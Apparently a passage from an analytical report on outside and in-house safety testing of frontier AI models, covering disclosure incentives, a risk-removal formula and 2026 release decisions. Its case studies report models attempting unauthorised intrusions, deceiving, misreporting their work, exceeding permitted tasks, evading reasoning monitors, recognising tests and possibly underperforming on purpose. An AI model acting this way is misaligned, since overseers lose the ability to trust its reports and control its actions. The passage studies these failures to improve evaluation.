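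Now suppose the evaluator announces only whether a developer scored at least 50. Developers that pass average 75, or 35 after the cost, compared with 25 for those that stay out. As long as people expect every developer that can pass to take part, half of all developers will do so, instead of a fifth. The public's typical error about a developer's score falls from about 21 points to about 14, even though the public never sees an exact score.

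*Test Design* finds that when developers choose the test themselves, pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, with a lower standard for passing than a planner acting for society would set. An AI evaluator could similarly be tempted to set an easy standard to attract clients.

A hospital that wants to know which attacks to prepare for, or an engineer who has to repair a filter, also needs more information than a pass mark. But the developers in these models fear what the public will think of them, so an evaluator could publish a simple result and give the details to the developer and the officials responsible for defence.

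### Where AI differs from these models

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the harm falls on buyers, who therefore pay less for a riskier product. A customer who uses Alder's model to write reports loses nothing if it would also help a stranger make a virus, so she has little reason to pay less for it. If all the harm in the earlier example fell on outsiders, Alder's sales would be the same whatever the test found, and the test would have no commercial value to Alder under either rule. Market pressure will probably do more to reveal unreliable products than dangerous ones. For the worst dangers, somebody other than ordinary customers has to give developers a financial reason to disclose, such as a government that buys only from developers who publish their test results.

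Developers can also repair many of the faults a test finds, whereas Polinsky and Shavell treat a product's risk as fixed. Suppose Alder could spend $2 million to reduce the harm from $50 to $10 and prove the reduction. Under a duty to publish, the test would then be worth $7 million to Alder instead of $1 million, so Alder would pay $3 million for it. A duty to publish is therefore much less likely to discourage tests when repairs are cheap. The repairs that followed work by CAISI and AISI suggest that some faults in safeguards are cheap to fix, but removing a dangerous ability from a model is harder than closing a gap in a filter. A law could strengthen the incentive to test by letting developers publish after the repair.

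Competition further weakens the incentive to test. Suppose Alder and one rival will share a market worth $100 million, and testing delays a launch by three weeks. If both test or both skip the test, they launch together and each gets $50 million. If only one tests, it gets $30 million and the other gets $70 million. Whatever the rival does, Alder gains $20 million by skipping the test, so it will test only if it expects the test to be worth more than that. The rival faces the same choice, and if both skip the test, neither gains market share. A rule that delayed both companies would also leave their market shares equal, but it wouldn't bind a third developer in another country.

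### A formula for the risk removed

A simple formula shows how these problems combine:

share of risk removed = participation × detection × effective correction

Participation is the share of total risk that comes from models whose developers agree to testing. Detection is the share of the risk in those models that the tests find, and effective correction is the share of the detected risk that repairs or restrictions remove.

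Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following figures are only an illustration. If participation is 80%, detection is 60% and correction is 50%, testing removes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of the risk. More than three-quarters of the risk remains, even though none of the three rates is very low.

Counting developers can overstate participation. If four out of five take part, but the fifth is responsible for half the risk, participation measured by share of risk is only 50%, and testing removes 15% of the risk. Improving one factor can also reduce another. Suppose the evaluator demands deeper access, which raises detection to 90%, but some developers refuse the test as a result and participation falls to 50%. Testing then removes 22.5% of the risk, slightly less than the original 24%.

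A reassuring result can also lead developers to take more risk. In the original case, testing removes 30% of the risk in the models tested. Suppose their developers then release them less cautiously, for example by dropping a waiting list or letting the models work with less supervision. If this raises the remaining risk from those models by 43%, testing no longer reduces risk (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). If the increase is 50%, the total risk, including that from untested models, is 4% higher than it would be without any testing.

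This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Releasing a model more widely after a good result may even be sensible, because more people benefit from it. The danger is greatest when developers treat a test that found few problems as proof that the model has few.

The formula also leaves out one benefit of testing. If hospitals and banks learn about a new kind of attack from a test, they can prepare for it even if the developer changes nothing.

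### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, developers made three decisions in response to alarming results. The first concerned Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities AISI also measured. During training, Anthropic suspected that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it arranged a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company, which began on 24 February.

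Anthropic's own testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of these findings, the company released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Outside testers, including government bodies, also examined the model, and Anthropic used their results in its overall risk assessment, but it attributes the restriction to its own tests.

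The restriction depended on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, who could have decided differently. It did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main written framework for dangerous models. In the same document, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A general release would apparently have complied with the policy.

The document also reports weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. The model got top marks on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions.

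The restriction covered one model, and Anthropic soon looked for a way to sell similar abilities. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic developed the Claude Fable models to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. This may be a good outcome if the safeguards on Fable work. The correction in the formula began as a near-total restriction on access and became a set of filters, so its effect now depends on how hard those filters are to defeat.

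### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

*Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes how OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

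OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then released the model generally but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. The announcement bases the rating on OpenAI's own evaluation and doesn't identify the experts, so the public can't tell whether any of them were outsiders. Astra's delay can't be credited to pre-release tests alone, because a recent accident, the Hugging Face break-in, had also led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its controls.

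OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that AISI, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both findings can be true because the two teams simulated different situations. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have formed too favourable a view of Astra, and AISI's result became public only after the launch.

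On 9 September, six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. This correction was useful, but it would have been more useful at launch.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, sometimes reported its actions inaccurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

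Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. This improvement may have contributed to the problem, because a model trained to persist may also persist when it should ask for permission. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance.

Of the three decisions, this is the clearest case of a test preventing a release, because OpenAI had a launch date and gave it up. OpenAI based its explanation on its own tests, and the published accounts don't credit an outside evaluator. News stories about the decision often also mentioned AISI's findings, but those concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The agent that got round OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September was also a different model. OpenAI still had a smaller new model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, and dropping the larger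 model would have been a harder decision without it.

### What followed with GPT-6.2 Astra

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after abandoning its predecessor and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better professional work and prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

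The system card's results are more mixed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That is close to one of the faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't show how much OpenAI had repaired since shelving that model.

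GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak. At launch, it also planned to limit the version that refuses fewer hacking requests to a smaller group that it approves separately.

The outside evaluators who examined the model didn't all agree with OpenAI or with one another. On biological dangers, OpenAI measured little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. On hacking, Irregular found no improvement, while AISI placed the model among the most capable. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is speculation, but OpenAI's own findings make it hard to dismiss.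 If thezvi is right, the detection figure in the formula could fall as models improve, even if evaluators do the same work.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gained OpenAI about two months, and it used some of that time to strengthen its safeguards. But the model it eventually released was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and in some respects harder to monitor, so the shelving did not permanently remove the danger.

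### Scores for keeping promises

Researchers have also tried to measure whether companies keep their voluntary pledges in general. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had by then signed the White House commitments, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average of 17%.

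These scores are out of date because they predate the agreements and releases of 2026. They also measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would score badly. This gives companies a reason to publish more, and it resembles Grossman and Milgrom's argument, in which people infer bad news from silence. But good security may require some secrecy, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

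A high score does not guarantee low risk either. Under the pledges, a company could test a model, describe the results and release it without fixing the problems it found. It would get full marks for testing in a study of compliance but no credit for correction under the formula.

### Comparisons that could show the effect of testing

The three release decisions don't show what would have happened without testing. Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview after its engineers simply used it for a few weeks. OpenAI might have delayed Astra because of the Hugging Face incident alone. The public also hears more about results that led to caution than about worrying results that a company decided to ignore. And because Anthropic and OpenAI both credit their own tests, these decisions provide little evidence about the effect of inviting outsiders to test.

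The most direct comparison would be to choose models at random for outside testing before launch, as the Gujarat researchers did with factories, and then have a separate team look for serious faults in every model. But there are too few models to do this. If the team found such faults in 60% of untested models and 40% of tested ones, researchers would need nearly 100 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

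Researchers could get more information from each model by choosing at random what the evaluator tests. Suppose AISI lists twenty types of attack on Alder's safeguards but has time to try only ten. It picks ten at random and reports what it finds, and Alder makes repairs. After the launch, a second team that doesn't know which ten were tested tries all twenty. If the ten types AISI tested succeed much less often than the other ten, the early test is probably the reason. Repeating this with ten models would give 100 results in each group, although results from the same model wouldn't be fully independent. Some repairs would also block attacks that AISI hadn't tried, which would make the test look less useful than it was. Evaluators shouldn't leave out an attack that already looks especially dangerous just to improve the experiment.

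That design measures repairs but not decisions about release. To study those, Alder could write down its release plan before seeing the outside results. The plan would state the launch date, who would get access and which safeguards would apply. Alder would give the sealed plan to someone outside the company, who would publish it some months after the launch. Readers could then see whether the results had made Alder more cautious, made it bolder or changed nothing. Alder might be tempted to write a reckless plan to make its response to the results look good, so the person holding the plan should check it against the company's internal schedules and budgets from the same week.
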